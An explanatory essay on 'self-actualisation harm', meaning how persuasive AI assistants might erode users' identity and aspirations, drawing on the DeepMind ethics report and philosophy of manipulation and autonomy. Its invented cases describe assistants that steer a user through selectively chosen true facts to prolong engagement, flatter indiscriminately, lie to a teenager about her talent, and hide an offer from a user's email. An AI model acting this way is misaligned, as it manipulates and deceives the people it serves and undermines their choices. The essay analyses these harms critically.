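# Self-actualisation harm from persuasive AI: how AI could undermine people's development of identity and worldview

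## What is self-actualisation harm, and where does the idea come from?

Self-actualisation harm is damage to a person's ability to develop their own identity, aspirations and view of the world, and so to pursue a life they find fulfilling. In AI ethics, the term refers to harm that conversational AI systems might do to their users, partly through persuasion and partly through habits of reliance that build up over months or years. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a report published by Google DeepMind in April 2024, introduced the idea to the field. It covers AI assistants, which it treats as software agents that take instructions in ordinary language and plan and carry out tasks for their users. The entry on self-actualisation harms is two paragraphs long, in a report of more than 200 pages.

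An invented case illustrates the idea. Owen is 23, with a degree in geography and a vague wish to build furniture for a living. He starts using an AI assistant every day, first for emails, then to plan his week, and eventually to decide what to do with his life. His conversations with it about office jobs last an hour, while those about woodwork tend to end quickly, so the assistant increasingly suggests office jobs. By the end of the year he works in account management, has done no woodwork since March, and tells friends that he was never really a practical person, a phrase he first read in one of the assistant's replies. Nobody lied to him, and he may even be content. The term reflects a worry that Owen has still lost something, though it is difficult to say what.

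### Self-actualisation in psychology

The term "self-actualisation" predates concerns about persuasive AI by decades. Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist who treated soldiers with brain injuries after the First World War, used it in the 1930s for what he considered the one basic drive of any organism, to realise its capacities as far as its condition allows. In 1943 the American psychologist Abraham Maslow borrowed the term, applied it only to human beings and placed it at the top of his hierarchy of needs. He used it to mean the desire to become what one is capable of becoming, which usually emerges once a person has enough food, safety, affection and esteem. It takes different forms in different people, so one might need to paint and another to raise children.

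Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist of the same generation, explained how the process goes wrong. He thought that people tend towards growth but also need the approval of others, and that this need can distort their growth. A child who gets affection only for behaving in certain ways comes to judge itself by those conditions. It then forms a self-concept (a set of beliefs about its own traits, abilities and values) that no longer fits what it feels and wants. Of the three, Rogers comes closest to Owen's case, because in his account approval alone can cause the harm.

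Maslow worked out what self-actualising people are like by studying people he already admired, including Lincoln and Jefferson, and critics have complained that the result reflects his own preferences about how to live. Gabriel and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the harms without an ideal type, as those that "hinder a person's ability to pursue a personally fulfilling life". The word "personally" seems to let the person concerned set the standard, but an assistant that changes the person may change the standard too. At 24, Owen judges his life by the values he holds at 24, and philosophers of autonomy disagree about which version of him should be the judge. The psychological literature doesn't directly help with this question. Gabriel and colleagues' two paragraphs on self-actualisation harm cite none of that literature, and what they share with Maslow and Rogers is mostly vocabulary.

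### Persuasion, rational persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) is a better source for the vocabulary of influence, and twelve of its twenty authors also worked on the DeepMind report. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that a person cannot refuse, such as a threat of injury. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Some writers use "persuasion" only for honest argument, and others extend it to threats. El-Sayed and colleagues include honest argument, manipulation and the many cases that mix the two, but not threats.

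Their definitions apply to the outputs of a generative AI system. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have the same effect, but by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, "in ways likely to subvert or degrade" the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. Much manipulation involves no deception, since exploiting someone's guilt, for example, need not make them believe anything untrue.

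El-Sayed and colleagues quote a definition of manipulation from earlier philosophical work that requires the manipulator to act intentionally and covertly. Their own definition drops both conditions and depends only on what the output is likely to do, so they avoid a dispute about whether a chatbot can intend anything. It covers reinforcing a belief as well as changing one, so an assistant that only agrees with its user can still fall within it. It also covers preferences, so an assistant that reduces Owen's desire to make furniture without changing any of his beliefs about it has persuaded him in their sense.

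They admit that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. They argue that manipulation wrongs a person through the process itself, whereas either kind of persuasion can have a bad outcome.

A more difficult problem for this topic is that the definitions apply to individual outputs, and Owen received thousands of them over the year. Each reply about office work might give him accurate salaries and sensible reasons, and so count as rational persuasion, even though the selection of topics over the year steered him. El-Sayed and colleagues note that long interactions allow persuasion in small and sometimes unnoticeable increments, but their definitions do not make it quite clear how to classify a slow drift made of individually innocent steps.

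### The passage of 2024, part by part

The two paragraphs come at the end of a list of harms that might follow if an assistant influences people by means other than rational persuasion. The other headings are physical and psychological harms, privacy harms, economic harms, and sociocultural and political harms. Gabriel and colleagues group several rather different harms under the last heading.

They first write that, through manipulation, an assistant may cause users to lose control over their "future life trajectory", and that small shifts in behaviour may add up over time to large changes that "may be viewed as problematic". They do not say who would view the changes this way. It could be the person before or after the changes, the family or a researcher, and in Owen's case these observers might well disagree. Accumulation is still the most distinctive idea in the passage, because it means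 the harm comes from many interactions together, and a test of any single answer would miss it.

Many AI systems try to learn a user's preferences in order to serve the user better. If the system also keeps optimising for some goal of its own, such as time spent in the app, it becomes hard to tell whether it is learning those preferences or steering them. Suppose Owen always leaned towards office work and the assistant slowly found this out. His log would show a growing interest in office jobs. It would show the same growing interest if he had no such leaning and the assistant favoured the topic because those conversations lasted longer. Both explanations fit the record of his behaviour, because the assistant's own suggestions helped to produce that behaviour. Telling them apart would require evidence from outside the record, such as a statement of what he wanted at the start, or a comparison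 with similar people who never used the assistant.

Gabriel and colleagues also warn that people who rely heavily on AI assistants for decisions may hand over important life choices. They think the risk is greater when the assistant is an expert sycophant, meaning a system that flatters the user skilfully, or when it produces confident, authoritative text that does not deserve trust. They expect people to trust themselves less and explore fewer of their own aspirations. The second effect is harder to notice, because people tend not to miss an ambition they never pursued.

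The second paragraph adds deskilling. Assistants that answer quickly and do tasks for people may reduce the need to learn skills or think critically, and people may lose a sense of competence and some chances for growth as a result. The paragraph also discusses communities, which could lose some of their power to decide their own course if assistants heavily influence public opinion or mediate democratic processes.

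These parts do not fit together neatly. The authors say that people lose control over their trajectory "through manipulation", but deskilling requires neither manipulation nor persuasion. A scrupulously honest assistant could cause it, and leave some aspirations unexplored, just by being convenient. So the harm is broader than the list it appears in, and an assistant that met every standard of rational persuasion might still cause part of it. The collective part fits worst. A town or country pursues a personally fulfilling life only by analogy. Losing democratic self-rule may well be a serious harm, but it looks different from what happens to Owen, and the passage offers no argument that they are the same kind of harm.

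The passage is also entirely conjecture. It describes what "may", "can" or "could" happen, and reports no experiment or observed case. This reflects the report's purpose more than a fault in it. *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with two of the report's 57 authors, describes the work as speculation about assistants that Google and other companies wanted to build. Such forecasts can help researchers decide what to study, but the passage is not evidence that assistants do hinder self-actualisation.

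### Where identity and worldview come in

The two paragraphs are about trajectory, agency, aspirations and competence, and do not use the words "identity" or "worldview". The broader definition, which includes harm to a person's identity and worldview, combines this passage with ideas from elsewhere.

Some of them come from other parts of the same report. In the executive summary, Gabriel and colleagues expect people to consult assistants when choosing life goals, so the technology may influence "who we want to be and to become". This is a concern about identity, though they don't call it that. In the chapter on anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to machines), they describe an assistant that tells each user only what that user finds pleasing, until people live in separate and polarised spaces of belief. They classify this as "disorientation", a harm to society, but it could equally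 count as damage to an individual's worldview.

Later work uses the word "identity" explicitly. Chandra et al. (2025) drew on a survey of 283 people to build a taxonomy of psychological risks from conversational AI, and one of its categories is "harm to identity and self-perception". *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in AI companionship, has a similar code for harm to identity or self-concept. The code's definition is much narrower than its name, since it covers users who come to see themselves negatively because of how the AI makes them feel. Owen would not fit this definition, because he thinks well of himself and what has changed is the content of his self-concept. A separate code in the same taxonomy, for users whose confidence falls, is close to the loss of self-trust in the DeepMind passage.

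*The Intercepted Self* (2025), a philosophical paper, contrasts a stable self, which has fixed interests and persists through time, with a relational self, which is always being formed through its dealings with other people and things. On the first view, an assistant that alters Owen's identity has tampered with something that already existed. On the relational view, everyone he has ever talked with has helped form his identity, so the fact that an assistant now does so too cannot by itself be the harm. Something must be wrong with how the assistant does it. The 2024 passage is compatible with either view, although its talk of losing control over one's trajectory fits the first better.

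The term "worldview" is harder to find. A Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) article on AI messages tailored to a single reader raises the concern that such systems could gradually reshape people's worldview, but it is commentary for a general audience, not a classification of harms. In the research on companions, the closest wording is in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which counts persuasiveness as a harmful trait because it might give a system extensive and lasting influence on users' beliefs, values and behaviours. Beliefs and values make up a worldview, but the paper classifies traits of the machine and does not specify what the person has lost.

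### How other classifications file the harm

El-Sayed and colleagues have no category of self-actualisation harm. This is a little surprising, because their paper shares many authors with the DeepMind report, which refers readers to it, then unpublished, for a fuller account of how AI influences people. They list eight harms from AI persuasion: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. They cover related ground under autonomy harm, which they define as the potential of AI systems to undermine or restrict a person's ability to make their own decisions, informed by reason, facts or other trustworthy information. Their example closely resembles Owen's year. A manipulative AI makes users increasingly reliant on it for choices about jobs and partners, and the users grow ignorant of their own circumstances, lose cognitive skills, or stop caring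 to use them.

Self-actualisation harm overlaps heavily with autonomy harm, but cases at the edges seem to distinguish them. There is a fair case for treating them as one category, since most of what Gabriel and colleagues describe involves weakening a person's own decision-making, and a shorter list of harms is easier to work with. But the autonomy category leaves out how the person's life goes afterwards. Someone might make each decision well, on good information, and still never try the things that would have suited them, because the assistant suggested only a few options. An assistant might also manipulate someone into a career that they come to love, which would harm their autonomy but perhaps not their self-actualisation.

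*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) has a similar gap. Its closest entry is "autonomy/agency loss", the loss of the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. This doesn't capture the concern about Owen, who pursues his goals energetically but may not have arrived at them independently. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) is even less applicable. Its categories include relational transgression, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations, but none concerns the user's identity or outlook. This may be partly because the taxonomy classifies harmful behaviours of the AI, and a harm that arises from a long series of pleasant replies contains no single behaviour to classify.

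The closest match in wording is in the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose curators collect risks from published frameworks and sort them under common headings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* counts over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks in the repository, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems reducing people's control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, become "cognitively enfeebled", or lose the ability "to shape a fulfilling life trajectory". The last phrase is close to the 2024 definition, so the repository includes self-actualisation harm as one consequence of lost autonomy but no longer gives it a separate heading. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The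 Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a short summary of the DeepMind report, does keep the term, listing "hindering users' self-actualisation" as one of eight risks in the relationship between a person and an assistant.

The repository also codes each risk by its cause. PromptRiskDB's *Self-Actualisation Harms*, a third-party copy of the record, lists this risk as caused by the AI, intentional, and arising after deployment. In the repository, "intentional" means that the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. That description fits an assistant that steers people to hold their attention, but not deskilling, which can happen without anyone aiming at it or expecting it. The copy omits the original passage's two sentences on deskilling, so the code fits the copy better than it fits the original.

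### The "AI-mediated self" review

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026) gives a broader view of how researchers describe such harms. It reviews 102 papers from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use interactive technology. It defines an AI-mediated self as one that emerges when AI systems modify, augment or generate parts of a person's self-expression or self-understanding.

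On 10 July 2025, they searched fifteen HCI venues (twelve conferences and three journals) for papers that combined a term for AI with a term such as "identity", "self-concept" or "agency". The search produced 325 records. They removed 45 that were duplicates, incomplete or unobtainable, 37 more based on their titles, and 141 after reading the abstracts. Nearly 70 per cent of the remaining papers date from 2024 and 2025. One author read the full set and coded a first sample of 20. All three authors then met weekly for eleven weeks to revise the coding scheme, which allowed a paper to fall under several headings. The first author applied the scheme to every paper.

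The review identified four domains of risk. The largest, with 72 papers, is agency and autonomy, which includes a study where users of recommender systems felt that a "puppet master" had arranged their choices in advance. The second, with 62 papers, is identity, authorship and self-perception. It includes research on American teenagers whose AI-assisted college essays were less personally meaningful than the ones they wrote alone. The third, with 57 papers, covers relationships and the handling of emotion, such as dependence on a chatbot that displaces friends. The fourth, with 48 papers, covers confidence, reflection and the making of meaning. Together, these domains include most of the individual harms in the DeepMind passage under other names, but they also give identity its own category, which the passage does not. The reviewers put Owen's problem well when they ask whether users are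 working towards a future they have considered and chosen, or towards one that the system has made convincing.

The counts record how many papers raise a concern, and the reviewers took these concerns mostly from discussion sections, where authors tend to speculate. The 72 papers on autonomy therefore do not amount to 72 findings that AI reduces autonomy, and the reviewers make no causal claim. "Agency" and "identity" were also among the search terms, which must have helped put those two domains at the top. The reviewers did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, and the paper gives one of its other counts, for studies that treat the self as a matter of values and meaning, as 44 in a table and 51 in the text. The search did not cover psychology, communication research or the main AI conferences. The review is good evidence that HCI researchers worry about AI and the self,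 and that the worry has grown quickly since 2024, but it was not designed to measure how common people like Owen are.

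## How does it differ from being deceived?

Owen's case is hard to describe because nobody lied to him. Self-actualisation harm seems to differ from deception in four ways. It changes the person who judges beliefs, rather than just a belief. It builds up over time, whereas a single message can deceive. It doesn't require a falsehood, because it can come from true statements that leave out other true ones. And it is harder to correct, because a person whose values have changed will judge the correction by those new values. These four differences are roughly right, but each needs some refinement.

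### One job, told two ways

Suppose a furniture workshop near Owen wants a trainee. He asks the assistant about the post, and it replies that applications closed on Friday, when they close in three weeks, so he does not apply. He still wants to build furniture, and if a friend tells him the real date in time, he will probably apply that evening.

Suppose instead that the assistant tells him nothing false for a year. It mentions that trainees earn little, that small workshops often close, that the work is hard on the back and that account managers get pensions. It could also mention that the workshop's last two trainees now run their own businesses, but it never does. By the end of the year, Owen knows that the post is open but does not want it.

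A false closing date matters only to someone who wants the job. The lie misinforms Owen without changing what he wants, while the year of true statements affects the wish itself. But much of what changed in him over the year is also belief. The idea that he was never really a practical person is a factual claim about him, and it may well be false. More depends on this belief than on the closing date. He uses the date once, but he may draw on his idea of what sort of person he is whenever he chooses a course, a hobby or a friend. This is a difference of degree, so false beliefs about oneself don't fit neatly under either deception or self-actualisation harm.

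Speed distinguishes self-actualisation harm from deception less clearly. Romance fraudsters lie to the same person for months, and one remark from a teacher can put a child off music for good. Self-actualisation harm typically builds up slowly, but its definition doesn't require this. Besides the small increments that long conversations allow, El-Sayed and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that generative AI brings a new kind of persuasion risk: a system can adjust its approach to each reply, and nobody reviews most of what it writes. If small effects do add up, all three features would help to change a person gradually, but they would also help to deceive someone over a long period.

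### How true statements mislead

The claim about falsehood needs the most revision, because deception requires a false belief but the deceiver's statements can all be true. A hundred independent facts might bear on whether the traineeship would suit Owen, fifty of them encouraging and fifty discouraging. Each is weak evidence. He is 1.1 times as likely to come across a given discouraging fact if the job is wrong for him as if it is right, and each encouraging fact counts equally in the other direction. If he started at even odds and heard all hundred, he would still be at even odds.

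Owen hears only the fifty discouraging facts. If he takes them for a fair sample, he multiplies his odds by 1.1 fifty times and gets about 117 to 1 against the job. Each fact is true and relevant, and taken alone it justifies the small step he makes. His mistake is to assume that the sample is fair. If he knew that the assistant would pass on only discouraging facts whatever the job was like, he would learn almost nothing about the job from each new one being discouraging.

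So the year of true statements leaves him with a false belief about where the balance of evidence lies, and on a broad view of deception it deceives him. Giving him the missing fifty facts is one way to test whether it did anything more. If only his beliefs changed, his odds should return to even. If he has also stopped caring whether he makes anything, the new facts may not change his mind, because many of them are reasons only for someone who does care.

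The lie is also easier to correct, because one sentence with a date in it would be enough. The year of true statements contains no false sentence to retract, so a friend would have to supply the omitted facts, point out the selection, and hope that Owen still minds. Even knowing about the selection may not be enough. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk describes a woman called Zaire, an online marketer and expert in targeted advertising, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, knows exactly why the advertisements appear, and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her choice anyway.

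Zaire already knows what a correction would tell her, and this doesn't protect her. Her case is invented, so although it makes it plausible that people can see through an influence and still change, it can't show how often they do. Her doubts don't prove that anything has gone wrong, either, since people approaching thirty reconsider such things even without advertising. Corrections also don't always undo deception, because people sometimes keep relying on a claim after learning that it was false, and people whose values have shifted sometimes shift back. The original contrast therefore has to be narrowed. New facts are the right kind of remedy for a false belief, even when they fail, but they may be the wrong kind for a changed value.

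### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, which might settle how to classify the two versions of Owen's story. An outcome harm results from what a person comes to believe or do. In one of their examples, an AI system uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder. A process harm lies in the way the system influenced the person, and it occurs even if everything turns out well. In their classification, manipulation causes process harm, either to a person's autonomy or to the integrity of their thinking. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, though it can lead to outcome harm, as manipulation can.

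The false closing date is easy to classify. It misrepresents information, so there is process harm when Owen relies on it, and the lost traineeship is an outcome harm. The year of true statements is harder to classify. If each message counts as rational persuasion, there is no process harm, and his changed outlook can count only as an outcome harm. That makes it harder to agree that he was harmed. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harms partly because people agree about them more readily, whereas whether an outcome is harmful depends heavily on context. Counting calories, for example, may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. A changed worldview must be among the hardest outcomes to agree about, particularly when the person is pleased with it.

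A footnote to the table suggests another answer. The paper does not count an argument as rational persuasion, however sound, if it is in a language the listener does not speak or jargon they cannot follow. It calls this disguised manipulation. The argument must therefore suit the listener as well as be sound. It seems a fairly small step to say that how a message fits with all the others matters too. Elsewhere, the paper lists cherry-picking, which means omitting relevant information or sharing it selectively, among the ways to alter the setting in which people choose, and it attributes some process harm to such alterations. Sharing only the fifty discouraging facts from a balanced hundred looks like cherry-picking, even though no single one of them does.

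The trouble with this answer is that everyone who gives advice has to select which facts to mention. Even a good careers adviser leaves most of them out. The basis of the selection is presumably what matters, and the scheme is less helpful there. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky of their six mechanisms of persuasion. For example, a system might recommend the train over the car by stressing speed to a traveller in a hurry and emissions to one who worries about the climate. This seems harmless for a single journey. But they also count as personalisation an assistant that learns that a user does not believe humans cause climate change, and then shows that user fewer opposing views. Over a year, that could entrench the user's worldview without a single obviously manipulative message.

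The year of true statements is probably best read as process harm if the assistant chose its facts based on something other than their relevance to Owen's question, such as how long they kept him talking. If it chose them for relevance but got the balance wrong, any harm is in the outcome. Two identical transcripts could therefore belong in different cells of the table.

### Must manipulation be hidden, or intended?

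The question of whether such facts about a message's source matter is part of a wider dispute about manipulation. In their 2019 work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. On their definition, as Klenk quotes it, the target is not conscious of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. They also require that the influencer act intentionally and that the influence stay hidden. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, because people who are persuaded or coerced know what is influencing them.

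Klenk rejects the requirement, and Zaire is one of his counterexamples. Another, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who gets his daughter to cancel a trip to New York by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The guilt trip works even though she can see what he is doing. Klenk also objects that the hidden view makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car buyer notices that the salesman is playing on his pride, then on that view no manipulation took place. Klenk thinks this puts the responsibility in the wrong place and makes it too easy for governments to educate the targets instead of restraining the manipulators.

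A defender of the hidden view can answer that the daughter either could have resisted, in which case she gave in to a bad reason, or could not, in which case her father coerced her. Klenk takes seriously a version of this problem, which is that once influence is in the open, it is hard to say what lies between persuasion and coercion. He responds by defining manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and the typical manipulator plans with great care. He compares it to sharing fake news to show which group one belongs to. People who do this don't pick the story for the reasons it gives,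 but unlike deceivers, they need not want anyone to believe a falsehood.

Some papers take intermediate positions on whether manipulation must be hidden. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) requires a successful, intentional attempt to influence someone's behaviour, but the influencer need not have intended to hide anything, only to have disregarded the fact that some aspect stayed hidden. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats covertness as a matter of degree, and suggests that many AI systems may already qualify as covert because people understand so little about how they work. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), which cites Klenk's earlier work, argues however that many hidden influences are not manipulative and that some important manipulative influences are not hidden.

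On the hidden view, each message is open, because Owen reads and understands it, but the series of messages seems hidden. He cannot see the pattern of omissions, and trying harder would not help him much, because he would need a list of the facts that the assistant left out. If manipulation also requires that somebody intended to steer him in this hidden way, the series is probably not manipulation, since a company that trains an assistant to prolong conversations may have no view about furniture. The compromise about disregard would include the company, provided that it set out to influence how Owen behaved and ignored that he couldn't see how it did so.

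On Klenk's account, every message is manipulative, including the accurate and useful ones, if the assistant or the company behind it chooses each topic because it keeps Owen talking, and would have chosen it whether or not it revealed any reason to him. There is then no puzzle about how innocent messages could add up to manipulation. However, the aim in this case is only to keep Owen talking, not to make him give up woodwork. So on this account he is manipulated into longer conversations, and the change in his ambitions is a side effect.

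The account is also very broad. Klenk accepts that it counts many ordinary sales and some parenting as manipulative, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. He even raises the possibility that machines cannot avoid manipulating people, because a system that doesn't understand what a reason is can hardly aim to reveal one. If that were right, calling Owen's assistant manipulative would no longer distinguish it from a good assistant.

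In a last variation, the assistant has no aim. Perhaps it favours office jobs only because its training text happened to contain more about them. Neither Klenk nor the defenders of the hidden view would call this manipulation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* looks instead at influence that is not accidental, which might include some cases like this, though it is hard to say what counts as an accident in a system whose habits nobody wrote by hand. Owen's year could still be the same in every detail. If he lost something in the other variations, he has lost it here too, so the harm cannot depend on whether the influence counts as manipulation.

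### When a lie does both

Deception can also cause self-actualisation harm. Suppose a girl of fifteen shows her stories to an assistant and asks whether she has any talent. It falsely tells her that she has none, and she believes it and stops writing. At twenty-five she writes badly, because she has had no practice, and she no longer thinks of writing as something she might want to do. If somebody now proves to her that the stories were good, she learns that the assistant was wrong about a fifteen-year-old she barely remembers being, but the correction comes ten years too late to undo the effects of believing it.

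In this case, one falsehood in one message changed what she believed about her talent. This is clearly deception, and it is also self-actualisation harm because it closed off a part of her life that she might have found fulfilling. The belief lasted because someone who thinks she has no talent avoids the practice that might have shown otherwise, and may discount praise when it comes. Flattery could do similar damage by keeping a person for years at something they have no gift for.

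The categories can overlap because they classify different things. Deception is a way of influencing someone, while self-actualisation harm is a way for someone's life to go worse. Deception can cause this harm, but the harm can also occur without deception, and some deception does little harm. The lie about the closing date, for example, would do little harm if Owen's friend rings in time.

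## When is a change in a person's identity a harm rather than growth?

A teacher who lends a fourteen-year-old the right novel may change what that child cares about for the next sixty years, and most people would call this education. Friends, books and marriages change people too, so we need a way to tell harmful change from ordinary growth. Gabriel and colleagues describe harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, but this leaves open what interest anyone has in staying as they are, or in changing one way rather than another. Long before chatbots existed, philosophers developed several tests for closely related questions, mostly about when a desire or value is really a person's own.

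An example makes the tests easier to compare. Beth is twenty, in the second year of a law degree, and has played the cello since she was seven. She talks to an AI assistant about her future for a year, then leaves law for a conservatoire. She is happy there and says music is what she cares about. These facts are the same in three versions of the story, which differ only in how the assistant behaves.

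In the open-argument version, the assistant recommends music and explains why. It also tells her what cellists usually earn, presents the case for staying in law, and answers her objections. In the praise version, it gives few reasons. It calls every recording she uploads remarkable, however well she played, and says little about her law essays. In the hidden-alternatives version, it handles her email and searches. Its arguments for music are sound, but it hides the law faculty's offer of a year's leave and an invitation to join a new course that combines law with performance. Beth believes she must choose between law and music by June.

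### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also have a second-order desire to be rid of that desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to move them to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Not every second-order desire is a volition. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* gives his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take it.

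An addict who hates his addiction wants not to be moved by his craving, but acts on it anyway. Frankfurt writes, in passages quoted in Pomona College course notes, that such a person can meaningfully describe the craving as a force other than his own. On the simplest test drawn from this work, a new desire is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection.

Beth passes the test in every version, because she wants to play and is glad that she does. She would fail if she practised six hours a day while wishing that the pull would go away. But the test depends only on how her desires fit together now, so it can't distinguish a change produced by argument from one produced by flattery or concealment. Frankfurt's willing addict also passes, though few people would describe his addiction as growth. He takes the drug from the same compulsion as the unwilling addict, but he approves of it and would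 try to restore the craving if it faded.

Holding this against Frankfurt is a little unfair, because he was trying to explain freedom of the will, not healthy development. In later work he held that it doesn't matter what caused a person to identify with a desire, but his 1971 article is less firm. There he writes that a person may feel unfree when he realises that the match between the desire he acts on and the desire he wants to act on "is not his own doing". Beth might well feel this if she learned that an assistant had arranged that match for her.

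### The history of the change

Gerald Dworkin, whose 1988 book on autonomy Gabriel and colleagues quote, adds the condition of procedural independence, which requires that nothing compromise or subvert a person's ability to reflect on themselves and decide rationally. Hypnosis and subliminal suggestion are standard examples of influences that violate it. The open-argument version seems to meet the condition, since arguing with Beth exercises that ability. The hidden-alternatives version doesn't, because the choice Beth reasoned about, though she reasoned well, wasn't the one she faced.

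Praise is harder to classify because it can improve a person's reflection. A cello teacher's encouragement, for example, can give a nervous student the confidence to consider music at all. In the praise version, the assistant's praise never varied with the student's playing, so she couldn't learn from it how good she was, which she needed to know to decide. That is probably enough for this version to fail the condition. However, the verdict depends on a view about which kinds of encouragement subvert judgement, which the condition doesn't supply. Dworkin recognised that somebody still has to separate the influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it. Making that distinction is nearly all of the difficulty in assessing a harm that might arise through ordinary friendly conversation.

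In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman accepts that no one's will comes out of nowhere, and tries to explain how a desire with outside causes can still be someone's own. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had they attended. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) extends the test from desires to values and character traits, which makes it more useful for questions about identity.

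Suppose that Beth now reads the complete log of her year, including the messages that the assistant kept from her. The open-argument log would probably not trouble her. After reading the praise log, she might laugh and say that she always knew the assistant was a flatterer, or she might stop trusting her love of the cello. In the hidden-alternatives version, she would surely be angry with the assistant, but she could believe that it treated her disgracefully and still want to be a musician. The same transcript can therefore get different verdicts for different people. This makes transcripts harder to grade, but it fits the definition of the harm by Gabriel and colleagues, which depends on what is personally fulfilling.

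By 2009 Christman no longer required people to identify with a trait. He required only that they would not be alienated from it if they reflected on its history under a variety of conditions. To be alienated from a trait is to feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of one's life. Quante (2013) criticises this change in *Autonomous by Default*. The weaker condition has some appeal, because people live contentedly with many traits they never positively endorsed, such as an accent. But somebody who drifted into a career and feels little about how it happened also meets the condition, and slow influence may well produce that sort of indifference.

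In 1983, the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which adjust to what seems possible through a process that the person isn't aware of. He illustrated them with the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He contrasted this process with deliberately training oneself to want less. He also proposed that a strict preference between two things is not autonomous if a change in the available options is enough by itself to reverse it. Learning complicates this test, because trying something can also change a person's mind about it for good reasons.

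Beth's options stay open in the open-argument and praise versions, so her preferences have nothing to adapt to and both versions pass Elster's check. In the hidden-alternatives version, the result depends on how she ranks her options once she learns of the combined course. She may put it first and still rank the cello above law, in which case her preferences never adapted and she lost an option. But perhaps she told herself, as June approached, that she had never liked law anyway, and finds that law matters more to her than the cello once she no longer has to choose. That would be sour grapes, and it would mean that the concealment changed her as well as misinforming her.

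### What the change leaves open to her

All of these tests depend on Beth's own attitudes and reasoning. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distrust such evidence, partly because people adapt to their circumstances. People who have lived in poverty for decades, for example, may learn to want very little and then say that they are satisfied. Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach is based instead on what a person is really able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and practical reason.

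London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the approach into a formal model of how AI systems can benefit or wrong someone. They write *b* for one way a person's life could go, as a list of the things she would be and do. It depends on her resources *x*, the conditions of her society *s*, her own characteristics *c*, such as her skills, and the way *f* in which she uses what she has:

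*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Information counts as a resource. *Q* is the set of lives open to her. A function *v* scores each life on each of her considered goals, so her possible lives need not fall into a single ranking. One life beats another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of lives in *Q* that no other life in *Q* beats.

A permissible interaction must leave her at least one life that reaches a minimum level of every basic capability. It must also respect her life plans. London and Heidari take this to mean that for every life *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), the set *Q*′ that remains after the interaction must contain some life *b*′ that scores at least as high as *b* on each of her goals. An assistant may therefore remove options, but it may remove those she has most reason to want only if it leaves her something at least as good,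 judged by her own goals.

Suppose Beth has two goals, to be useful to the public and to play well, and scores her possible lives out of ten on each. A legal career gets 9 for usefulness and 2 for playing, the conservatoire gets 3 and 9, and the combined course gets 7 and 6. No life beats another on both goals, so all three are in *M*(*Q*, *v*). If the assistant hides the combined course, neither remaining life scores at least 7 for usefulness and at least 6 for playing, so the life-plan condition fails. Beth is still well above any minimum, because a contented cellist has all of Nussbaum's capabilities, except perhaps part of practical reason.

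This result depends on the assistant having intercepted the invitation. The condition compares the options open to her before and after an interaction. If the assistant had only failed to mention a course she would not otherwise have heard of, it would have taken no option away from her, though it might still be a poor adviser.

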